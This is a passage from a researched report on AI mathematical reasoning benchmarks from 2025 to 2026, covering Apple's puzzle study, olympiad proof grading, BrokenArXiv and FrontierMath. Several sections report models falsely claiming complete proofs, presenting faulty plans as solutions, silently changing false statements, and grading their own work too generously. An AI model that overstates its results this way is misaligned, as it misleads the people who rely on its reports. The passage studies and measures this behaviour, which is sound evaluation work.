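Not every reasoning model of the time failed at three pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro using Apple's prompts with minor changes, it had little trouble with the two-seat puzzles. It also reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat.

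The number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. With a four-seat boat, two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips without breaking the safety rule, because every actor stays with the right agent. A three-seat boat cannot hold two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and plan ahead to keep everyone safe.

This also affects the most striking result in Khan and colleagues' paper. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and a three-seat boat, and in some attempts it called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". When it could run code, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, which was probably easier because of the extra seat. The five-pair puzzle gives a better comparison, and o4-mini solved that too once it could run code, by writing a program that searched through the possible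 positions. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also solved it with code. On the 20-pair puzzle, GPT-4o ran a faulty plan and presented the result as a solution, while o4-mini found the fault in its own first plan by simulating it and then switched to moving whole pairs.

### A joke with a correct objection

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did most of the writing of Lawsen's comment. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces Lawsen's explanation that he had intended "obvious satire". He realized that he had "messed up" after a researcher told him that conference submissions were often of about the same quality. By then the comment had spread widely, and VentureBeat had presented it as a new paper in the debate. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an "error-ridden joke".

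It did contain errors, and one of them made the argument look much better than it was. The first version assumed that a model writes out its whole list of moves again after every move. For a solution with M moves, this takes about

10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1) tokens

Six discs would need about 20,000 tokens and seven about 81,000, so a 64,000-token limit would cause a collapse at seven discs, close to where Apple had found it. But readers pointed out that the models did not write their answers in the way this calculation assumes. The corrected version puts the ceiling at 12 or 13 discs, yet still states that its "high-level conclusion remains unchanged". Its reference list also gives Apple's paper the catalogue number of *DeepSeek-R1*.

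The objection about River Crossing is still correct, and anyone can check it. Khan et al. and Dellibarda Varela et al. both cite Lawsen's comment as a serious contribution.

### A million moves without a mistake

Much of the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi may come from small errors that accumulate over a long solution, as in Dziri and colleagues' formula. R1 solved the eight-disc puzzle, which takes 255 moves, in 18.2% of attempts and collapsed at nine discs. If its error rate was constant, it made an error in about 0.67% of moves. At that rate, it would solve the nine-disc puzzle, which takes 511 moves, about 3% of the time. The drop looks sudden because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

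Shojaee and colleagues argued against a related explanation, that models fail because they pick tokens partly by chance. They made R1 always choose the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight discs, so unlucky picks do not fully explain the failure. But the most probable token can also be wrong, and without chance the attempts are nearly identical, so one wrong move can spoil all of them. They also found that Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with ten, which fits a constant error rate less well.

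*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a cleaner test. Models had to write the first moves of a ten-disc solution, and the disc labels were shuffled so that the models could not recite a memorized solution. The prompt gave a rule for choosing the disc, based on the move's number in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100, whose last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. The same was true on one of Dziri and colleagues' tasks, finding the largest sum from a list without using neighbouring numbers.

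*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such an error from a small model, Qwen3-4B, which solved the seven-disc puzzle correctly up to move 22. Under the binary rule, the smallest disc moves on every odd-numbered move, but on move 23 the model put disc 5 on top of disc 3. It then made more invalid moves and reported the puzzle as finished at move 63, although the solution takes 127 moves.

If the errors are small and mostly independent, a system that checks every move should get much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built one for the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning. Each request contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. The system repeated the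 request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the next request. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong.

If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins the vote with probability

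1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)³)

With one wrong answer in 1,000, roughly the rate that Meyerson and colleagues saw for short answers, a wrong move wins about once in a billion votes. The chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error is then about 99.9%. Without voting, the model would make about 1,000 mistakes. The errors were not perfectly independent, since one move needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

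The error rate per move also stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added discs. But they gave the model the strategy, and an ordinary program counted the votes and passed the model's updated position to the next request. The experiment therefore shows that even a small model can carry out a very long plan when something else catches its errors. It doesn't test whether the model could find the plan, although models given no strategy most often suggested this one.

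Apple's finding that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in one answer has held up. The Tower of Hanoi results are much weaker evidence of a barrier to reasoning, because accumulated small errors can explain most of them. Such errors cannot easily explain failures on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, where the difficulty is finding a plan, but Gemini's results show that this weakness was not general among reasoning models.

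### Settings that lowered scores

Apple's token limit and impossible puzzles hid what models could do, and other evaluations have had the same problem. In their account of the MathArena platform, Dekoninck and colleagues list cases in which their own settings had hidden models' abilities.

One case involved Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require programming. The prompt, which Balunovic and colleagues print, allowed a model to run code up to 20 times and encouraged it to do so "quite liberally". In September 2025, 20 runs were more than enough for every model. A few months later, a user reported that the limit was probably holding back some open models. The team raised it to 200, and DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. Closed models had kept more closely to the limit and gained less. The same limit had applied to every model, but it meant the benchmark had been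 measuring whether they could solve a problem within 20 runs.

The prompt for other benchmarks contained the phrase "think step by step", which made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early. The model scored well below Google's published figures and failed some fairly easy problems while solving harder ones. Its score rose significantly when the team removed the phrase. Asking for a chain of thought had greatly helped GPT-4 with happy numbers in 2023, so a prompting technique that helps one generation of models can harm a later one.

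Some faults mainly affected hard problems, so they looked like limits on the models' ability. The servers for the Chinese model GLM cut off requests that had been idle for several minutes, most often on problems that needed long reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect on AIME 2026 but did poorly on a harder set, where it repeatedly hit its token limit. The fix was a setting that Anthropic's software warned users to avoid because it was outdated. A graph of either model's accuracy against difficulty would have shown a drop much like the one in Apple's paper.

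Hard benchmarks also tend to collect faulty questions. For its Apex set, MathArena looked for competition problems that the best models could not solve. It had 24 at a late stage, and closer checking reduced them to 12. Such a high share of faulty questions is to be expected. If 2% of candidate questions are faulty and models fail 2% of the sound ones, about half of the questions that no model solves will be faulty.

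Dekoninck and colleagues found several of these problems because their scores were lower than the developers' own or because users complained. Faults that lower a score are therefore easier to find than faults that raise it, since few developers will report that a model scored too high. The corrections are still convincing where changing one setting made a large difference, as on Project Euler.

### Old models in new papers

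Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* appeared in June 2025 and tested models released between December 2024 and February 2025. Apple's page for the paper links it to NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference held that December, when the newest of those models was about ten months old. Shojaee and colleagues had by then added experiments to answer their critics, but the revised paper still covers the same models.

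Ten months is much shorter than the gap of nearly three years that Bowman found in papers from 2021, but models were improving faster. MathArena estimates that o4-mini, the best model in May 2025, would score 17.6% on its current research questions. By October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.6%, an average gain of nearly four points a month. At that rate, a ten-month delay corresponds to more than 35 points.

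People also keep citing such results after better models appear. In November 2025, three months after the release of GPT-5, Meyerson and colleagues cited Apple's experiments as the performance of "state-of-the-art LLMs". They wrote that success falls to zero after five or six discs, although R1 had still solved some eight-disc puzzles. They also wrote that a long solution "inevitably" goes wrong after a few hundred steps at most. They made their own million moves with gpt-4.1-mini, which had come out in April 2025, two months before Apple's paper.

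## Olympiad proofs, 2025 to 2026

Olympiads set new problems every year and give marks for complete proofs, so they are a good test of how quickly a result about language models goes out of date. In March 2025, the best models available scored just under 5% on the American olympiad. A year later, the best new model scored 95% on the next set of problems.

### Six new problems

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), held on 19 and 20 March. Contestants have two days to write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. The researchers tested the models within hours of the problems' release, so contamination was practically impossible.

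The first version of the paper covered six reasoning models, including o1-pro, o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every problem four times. The prompt required every step of the proof, not just the result. Four judges graded the solutions without knowing which model had written them, and two of them graded each problem independently. All four had been on a national olympiad team or had reached the final stage of selection for one.

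The USAMO does not publish its marking schemes, so the judges wrote their own, with points for partial progress. On Problem 1, about the digits of a large power, a solution earned one point for a formula for each digit, three for rearranging it into a usable form, two for showing that the digits are large enough, and one for finishing the argument.

None of the six models scored above 5%. A later version of the paper covers eleven models. Of the 168 solutions the seven weakest wrote, only one got full marks, an attempt at Problem 1 by xAI's Grok 3. Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning".

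### Errors, boxes and small cases

The judges recorded the first serious mistake in each solution and sorted them into four classes. The most common were errors of logic. Claude 3.7, for example, proved something for one index and then treated it as proved for all. In the second class, a solution relied on an unproved or false assumption, as when o3-mini assumed that a point lay outside a circle. The third class, which the researchers called creativity, covered solutions whose whole strategy was wrong. One problem describes a game that Alice can always win, but most models set out to prove that Bob wins. The fourth class was errors in algebra or arithmetic, which were fairly rare except in R1's solutions.

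Sampling more attempts often didn't help, because a model tended to use the same wrong strategy each time. The models also skipped steps, and o3-mini often labeled a step trivial when the proof depended on it.

Problem 5 shows why success on final-answer benchmarks was a poor guide to these scores. It asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

(C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

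is a whole number for every positive n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for the first four values of k. Odd values fail, and a few more trials suggest that every even value works. That is the correct answer, and a final-answer benchmark would give it full marks. The hard part is to prove that even values work for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 of the seven points.

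Petrov and colleagues often saw models assert that a pattern from small cases held in general. They also noticed that models tended to put a final answer in a box, even when the problem asked only for a proof. During reinforcement learning, models usually have to box their answers so that a program can find them. On Problem 5, Alibaba's QwQ-32B found that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then concluded that the answer had to be a single whole number and boxed only 2.

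Petrov and colleagues blamed this kind of training for the boxed answers. Their explanation is plausible, since DeepSeek later found that models rewarded only for final answers often write invalid proofs. But Petrov's team inferred the cause from reading solutions and did not compare models trained in different ways.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The only notable exceptions were two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 admitted that it could not give a rigorous solution. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay he wrote with Davis, Marcus considered the models' false claims more serious than their low scores, because many professional mathematicians would also struggle with USAMO problems. The essay argues that the important challenge is to get models to say "I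 give up".

Some readers had suggested that better prompts would raise the scores. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody had shown this. They added that if prompts did help, the models would have more mathematical ability than their scores suggested but would be worse at judging when to use it, since contestants don't need to be told to think hard. They also pointed to Google's AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs that a program checks, so it can fail to find a proof but cannot present a wrong one as correct.

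The prompt may have encouraged false claims, though. It required a full proof, with marks deducted for missing steps, but did not invite the models to admit a gap. For a later competition, the MathArena team told models that admitting uncertainty was much better than making an incorrect claim.

### Correct answers without proofs

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) found much the same weakness at about the same time. Seven evaluators with olympiad medals or doctoral training read the models' solutions to 455 problems from the 2009 to 2023 shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). R1 did best, with 3.8% of its solutions fully correct, followed by o3-mini with 3.3% and o1 with 1.9%. Neither o1-mini nor Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking produced a fully correct solution. The problems had been public for years, so contamination could only have made these scores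 too high.

Some of the problems have a final answer. R1 found the right one 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct. In an example that the paper uses as an illustration, the task is to find every function f for which

f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y)

for all real x and y. The model tries f(x) = kx, sees that it works, and stops. The answer is right, but nothing in the solution rules out other functions.

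The evaluators sorted the errors into six types, including circular arguments and proofs by example. In four of the five models, the most common error was inventing a false fact or theorem. Proof by example was more common on problems with a final answer, where a few test cases are often enough to guess the answer.

Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that correct answers often came from pattern recognition or shortcuts rather than genuine reasoning. This claim has better support than most claims about mechanism, because people read the models' arguments. Still, a written solution can leave out work the model did. The researchers saw R1 and Gemini struggle to decide which calculations to include in the reasoning they produced before writing their solutions.

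The samples also seem to be smaller than 455. No whole number of correct solutions out of 455 rounds to 3.8%, but 4 out of 104 does, and the other percentages for R1 fit 104 too. Its 63.2% fits 12 out of 19. The finding that none of R1's correct answers had a valid proof may therefore be based on a dozen solutions.

The models were no better at recognizing correct proofs than at writing them. When shown one correct and one clearly flawed solution to the same problem, they picked the correct one 46% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote that language models "are incapable of verifying" such solutions. When Petrov and colleagues used models as graders, o3-mini gave its own USAMO solutions an average total of 19.5 points out of 42, while human judges gave them 0.9.

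### Five days in March

The main result of *Proof or Bluff?* changed as the researchers added newer models. The table lists some of them by release date.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Total (of 42) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | January | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Grok 3 | February | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
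| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 25% |
| o4-mini | April | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 19% |
| o3 | April | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1, new version | 28 May | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 30% |

The four newest models got nearly all their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. The new R1 solved Problem 1 on every attempt but scored close to zero on the four harder problems. The judges could tell that these solutions came from models added later, so the grading was not fully anonymous.

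Two papers from the MathArena team disagree about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the contest. Petrov and colleagues write that it was available before the problems became public. Dekoninck and colleagues, in a 2026 paper with several of the same authors, write that the best model released before the contest scored just below 5%. The dates support the 2026 paper. The contest ended on 20 March, and the Gemini version the researchers tested was released on 25 March, as the "03-25" at the end of its name indicates.

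Five days would hardly have been enough to train a model on the new problems, so contamination is unlikely to explain Gemini's score. The original finding was correct for the models available at the time of the contest, but within a week another model scored five times as high.

### Gold medals and doubts

At the IMO in July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Both scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

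Publicly available models did much worse on the same problems. Balunovic and colleagues had each model write 32 proofs per problem and pick one through a knockout tournament that it judged itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3 points. GPT-5, released a few weeks after the contest, averaged 16, three short of a bronze medal. After looking at some of the rejected proofs, one grader estimated that the models would have scored under 10% without this selection. Claims that language models scored under 40% and that they reached gold-medal level were therefore both accurate that summer, but for different models.

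Some of the faults from March had become less common. Balunovic and colleagues saw fewer boxed proofs and fewer invented theorems.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about new abilities. It relies on difficulty ratings by a coach of the US team, who rated the five problems that the models solved from 5 to 25 and the sixth 50. That left no problems in between, where a new ability might have shown. AI systems had already solved problems harder than those five. AlphaProof solved an IMO problem rated 40 in 2024, and Google announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30.

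The sixth problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025-by-2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112, while an obvious arrangement takes 4,048. No language model found the answer or proved that it is the smallest.

Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. The experimental models could submit only one solution to each problem, and their five proofs had no logical gaps. In March, the article's author had written that models like o3-mini seemed to have much of what they needed for USAMO problems, and that small improvements could enable them to solve such problems. This forecast held up better than the view that models were still far from olympiad level.

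In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl raised other objections. Models often generate several solutions and submit the best, which she compared to letting a group of students work separately and hand in their best attempt. The IMO's president had said that the organization could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used. Contest problems also differ from research problems, which can each take years. Riehl wrote that she would never trust a language model's proof that she could not verify herself, and wanted such proofs in a form a program can check.

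### Official graders and perfect scores

The Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates, provided a better-controlled test in December 2025. Its organizers agreed to grade six sets of AI-generated solutions, each covering all 12 problems. Dekoninck and colleagues corrected the formatting where necessary but did not change the mathematics. The official graders used the same rubrics they used for students. They knew the solutions came from AI but not which system had produced them.

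DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three contestants. It used a procedure of repeated drafting and checking that DeepSeek had developed for DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained by rewarding whole proofs.

This result largely resolves the complaint about undisclosed methods, since DeepSeek had published the procedure and the graders were independent of the company. Riehl's objection about multiple attempts still applies, because the procedure can begin with 64 drafts of a proof. That objection is fair when someone compares a model with students, but it matters less to a mathematician who wants a correct proof, provided the system can pick out the correct draft by itself.

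AI systems got perfect scores at the IMO for the first time in July 2026. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports the perfect score of a system from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company also known as RedNote. The Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that Huawei's system also scored 100%. Companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished. They had to submit solutions by a deadline, and the rules allowed no human help. Xiaohongshu submitted its solutions to the IMO organizers for grading.

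According to InternetUA, the investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. All four scored 42 out of 42.

Epoch AI was right that the 2025 gold medals left the models' upper limit unclear, but the 2026 scores show that models can solve the hardest problems on an IMO paper. Only seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores. No olympiad result can refute Riehl's point that research is different. Riehl herself noted that the start-up Harmonic had published computer-checked proofs for five of the six 2025 problems. Most olympiad proofs by language models, however, still need a competent grader.

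### Grading the 2026 USAMO

The MathArena team repeated its USAMO test in March 2026, this time with language models doing much of the grading. Dekoninck and colleagues first had Gemini 3.1 Pro draft a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions. Many of the drafts were too rigid and penalized small variations on a valid approach, so the researchers rewrote most of them. Gemini then put every proof into a standard format, so that style would influence the judges less.

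Three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded each proof and could run code to check calculations. If their scores were close, the lowest one counted, because language models tend to grade too generously. The researchers meant "close" to be within one point out of seven, but a bug made it two. If the scores were further apart, each model read all three assessments and graded again, and the lowest new score counted.

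Finally, people reviewed every solution. The table shows how three models' scores depended on who graded them.

| Proofs written by | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

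Gemini and Claude gave too many points to the weaker proofs, including their own. GPT-5.4 matched the final human scores almost exactly. A year earlier, Mahdavi and colleagues had found that models could barely tell a correct olympiad proof from an obviously flawed one, and concluded that language models could not verify such proofs.

The human reviewers had read the jury's explanations, so their match with the jury is not quite as good as it looks. On the two geometry problems, where the models had written pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every error worth considering, so they would not have caught an error that all three judges missed. But those two problems account for only a third of the marks. Even if all of GPT-5.4's geometry proofs had earned zero, it would still have scored about 62%, more than twice the best score on the 2025 problems.

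GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 98.2%, which is consistent with losing three points out of 168 over four attempts at the whole contest. Other models scored from 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro down to 44.6% for Step 3.5 Flash, the lowest score that Dekoninck and colleagues list.

Models had already used algebra in their geometry proofs in 2025. All nine correct solutions to that year's USAMO geometry problem relied on long calculations, and Petrov and colleagues worried that this approach would rarely work on harder problems. At the 2025 IMO, Google's and OpenAI's models used paragraphs of algebra for a step that a person can see from a picture and explain in a sentence. The 2026 scores suggest that the models were still working this way but had become much better at it.

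### Asking for proofs of false statements

A model can write excellent proofs and still claim success when it fails. The MathArena team tests for this with BrokenArXiv, a benchmark in which they ask models to try to prove false statements. For the first version, from March 2026, a language model changed true results from recent papers into plausible false ones, and people checked them. An honest response got full marks, even if it only admitted failure.

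One of the statements is about a game played on a network of lights that all start on. Pressing a light switches it and its neighbours. According to the paper behind the question, pressing every light once is the only way to turn them all off exactly when every light has an even number of neighbours and the number of matchings is odd. A matching is a set of connections, no two of which share a light, and the empty set counts as a matching. The false version has "perfect matchings" instead, which are matchings that include every light.

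Four lights in a square refute the false version. Pressing all four toggles each light three times, which turns it off, and no other set of presses turns them all off. The square has seven matchings but only two perfect ones, so the false version wrongly excludes it. Most models found this counterexample, but Claude Opus 4.6 found it in only one of four attempts. In the other three, it "proved" the false statement once and corrected the statement twice without saying so.

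GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on the March edition of BrokenArXiv, in the same month that it scored 95.2% on the USAMO. Since an honest response got full marks, at least 63% of its responses must have claimed to prove the false statement or altered it. Models therefore still claimed too much after they had become good at olympiad proofs, as Davis and Marcus might have expected.

Checking their own work helped some models. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave models up to two rounds to criticize and revise their proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 34.8%, but GLM 5.1's hardly changed. The models mostly tried to repair the proof instead of questioning the statement. They also showed a bias towards agreement when asked to decide whether a statement was true. Gemini correctly judged 81.3% of the true statements and 60.7% of the false ones.

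The August 2026 edition is harder, because its false statements are conjectures and predictions that new research has refuted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it could not prove the statement in the other 91.

A model that always gave up would also make no false claims, and would get 66.7% under the new scoring. To check whether a model was just being cautious, the researchers tested the newer GPT-6.1 Sol on 53 false statements from the September edition and the 53 corresponding true ones, with two attempts at each.

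| GPT-6.1 Sol's response | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| Says the statement is false | 55 | 2 |
| Admits that it has no complete proof | 49 | 34 |
| Claims a complete proof | 2 | 70 |

The model clearly distinguished between the two kinds. Its two false proofs and two wrong rejections all concerned the same question. In each case it relied on a 1996 theorem that the new paper had just shown to be wrong, a mistake a specialist could easily have made.

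Other current models score far below the 66.7% that a model would get by always giving up. On the September edition, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 26.7% and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 27.7%. Under the scoring rules, a score of 26.7% means that in at least about 60% of its responses, the model either claimed to prove the false statement or changed it in a way that earned at most one point out of three. No open model has beaten 66.7% either.

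In 2025, Petrov and colleagues found that models wrote invalid proofs of true statements. BrokenArXiv covers only part of this problem. Its grader checks what a response claims but not whether the argument is valid, so it would not detect a faulty proof among GPT-6.1 Sol's 70.

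## Benchmarks that stopped separating the best models, 2025 to 2026

GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher. Between 2024 and 2026, top scores also approached the maximum on most other mathematical benchmarks, including one that its makers thought might remain difficult for decades.

### Near the ceiling

Dekoninck and colleagues combine results on the MathArena platform with a formula from item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare exam questions. The formula gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty d. The chance that the model solves the question is

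p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d)))

where α measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose α is 1. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model one unit better solves it 73% of the time. If the two models are instead 3.5 and 4.5 units above the difficulty, they solve it 97.1% and 98.9% of the time. They are still one unit apart in ability, but the gap between their scores has shrunk from 23 points to less than 2. A test that is far too hard shrinks the gap in the same way.

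Chance easily swamps a gap of 2 points. AIME has 30 questions, and a model with a 97% chance of solving each one has a standard error, the typical size of chance variation in its score, of

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 30) = 3.1 percentage points

or about one question. If it competes with a model that has a 99% chance on each question, and both get one attempt, the better model comes first only about half the time. They tie 39% of the time, and the weaker model wins 12% of the time.

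If 2% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 98%. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong keys, either by luck or because it memorized them. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K's problems contained serious errors. This hardly mattered in 2021, when a version of GPT-3 scored 20.6%. By 2024 the best models scored about 95%, so errors in the benchmark could have accounted for up to two fifths of their apparent mistakes.

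### How long each test lasted

| Test | Early score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% (2021) | 94.8% (January 2025) |
| GSM8K | 56.5% (2022) | about 95% (2024) |
| AIME | 9% (GPT-4o, 2024 exam) | 97% (GPT-5.5, 2026 exam) |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | under 2% (November 2024) | 87% (mid-2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) |
| MathArena Apex | 0% for four leading models (August 2025) | 80% (2026) |

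MATH lasted longest, at nearly four years. Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of research problems and lasted 14 months.

A benchmark that no longer separates the best models can still separate weaker ones. Dekoninck and colleagues consider AIME and HMMT useful for evaluating small models and for checking whether a new training method works. But they have retired all of MathArena's competition benchmarks because of saturation and possible contamination.

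A high score can also hide a weakness. GPT-5.5 scored 94.9% on Kangaroo 2025, a multiple-choice contest for schoolchildren in which many questions depend on a picture. It scored about as well on much harder contests without pictures. Dekoninck and colleagues found that models often made mistakes when they had to reason directly about an image and could not easily describe it in words.

### FrontierMath

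The research group Epoch AI tried to build a benchmark that would last. In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private to prevent contamination.

FrontierMath is a final-answer benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem. It submits a short program that returns the answer, and gets one point or none.

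FrontierMath's original 300 problems came in three tiers. The Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) compares Tier 1 to difficult undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 to advanced graduate work, and Tier 3 to the exploratory problems of an early doctoral student. At launch, the leading models solved less than 2% of the 300 problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest tier might hold AI back for several more years.

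In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent weeks on a small research project in their own field, then condensed the result into a question a program could mark. The best model scored about 5%. Across all runs, the models had together solved only three problems, using assumptions that were correct but not fully justified. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not be able to solve some of the problems for decades.

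### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI did not disclose this at launch. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing its o3 model. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but many of them did not know. Epoch AI conceded that it should have communicated with them more systematically and openly.

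The arrangement also raised doubts about the scores. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. No other developer has this access. OpenAI could have trained on the problems or released whichever version of a model did best on them.

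Epoch AI held back the rest so it could compare the two groups. The table includes an earlier comparison from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI held back only 53 solutions, so the difference has a standard error of between 7 and 8 points. The comparison is also a weak test because OpenAI had the questions for those 53 problems too. On Tier 4, the models did much better on the problems OpenAI had never received, probably because those problems happened to be easier. Neither difference was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 Pro.

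Scores from other companies' models are better evidence. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch AI's results for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic built without access to the private problems. The model scored 87% on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, where GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. High scores evidently did not require OpenAI's access, although that access could have helped some of OpenAI's earlier models a little.

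OpenAI's tests on FrontierMath gave higher scores than Epoch AI's. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an Epoch AI researcher reports 11% for o3-mini and doubts that the public could get the higher scores from the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests several reasons for such differences. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computation per problem, and it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

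### Errors in two fifths of the problems

By late 2025, an open question was how much of FrontierMath existing models could solve with enough attempts. On many benchmarks, pass@k rises roughly with the logarithm of k, which would eventually take it close to 100%. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times to see whether this held for FrontierMath, and reported its conclusion in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

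Errors in the benchmark probably caused part of that ceiling. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and most of the flags seemed valid. If a third of the problems had wrong answer keys, a model that solved everything correctly would score about 67%.

According to henry, OpenAI found more errors than expected in the benchmark while testing its models. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked each problem the models flagged. In June, Epoch AI released a corrected version that changed or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42% (135 changed and 12 removed).

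Experts had written and vetted these problems, yet many errors went unnoticed for a year or more. Low scores probably helped hide the errors, because when models fail most of a test, a problem with a wrong answer key looks like any other hard problem. Once models solve most of the sound problems, people have more reason to check an answer that disagrees with the key.

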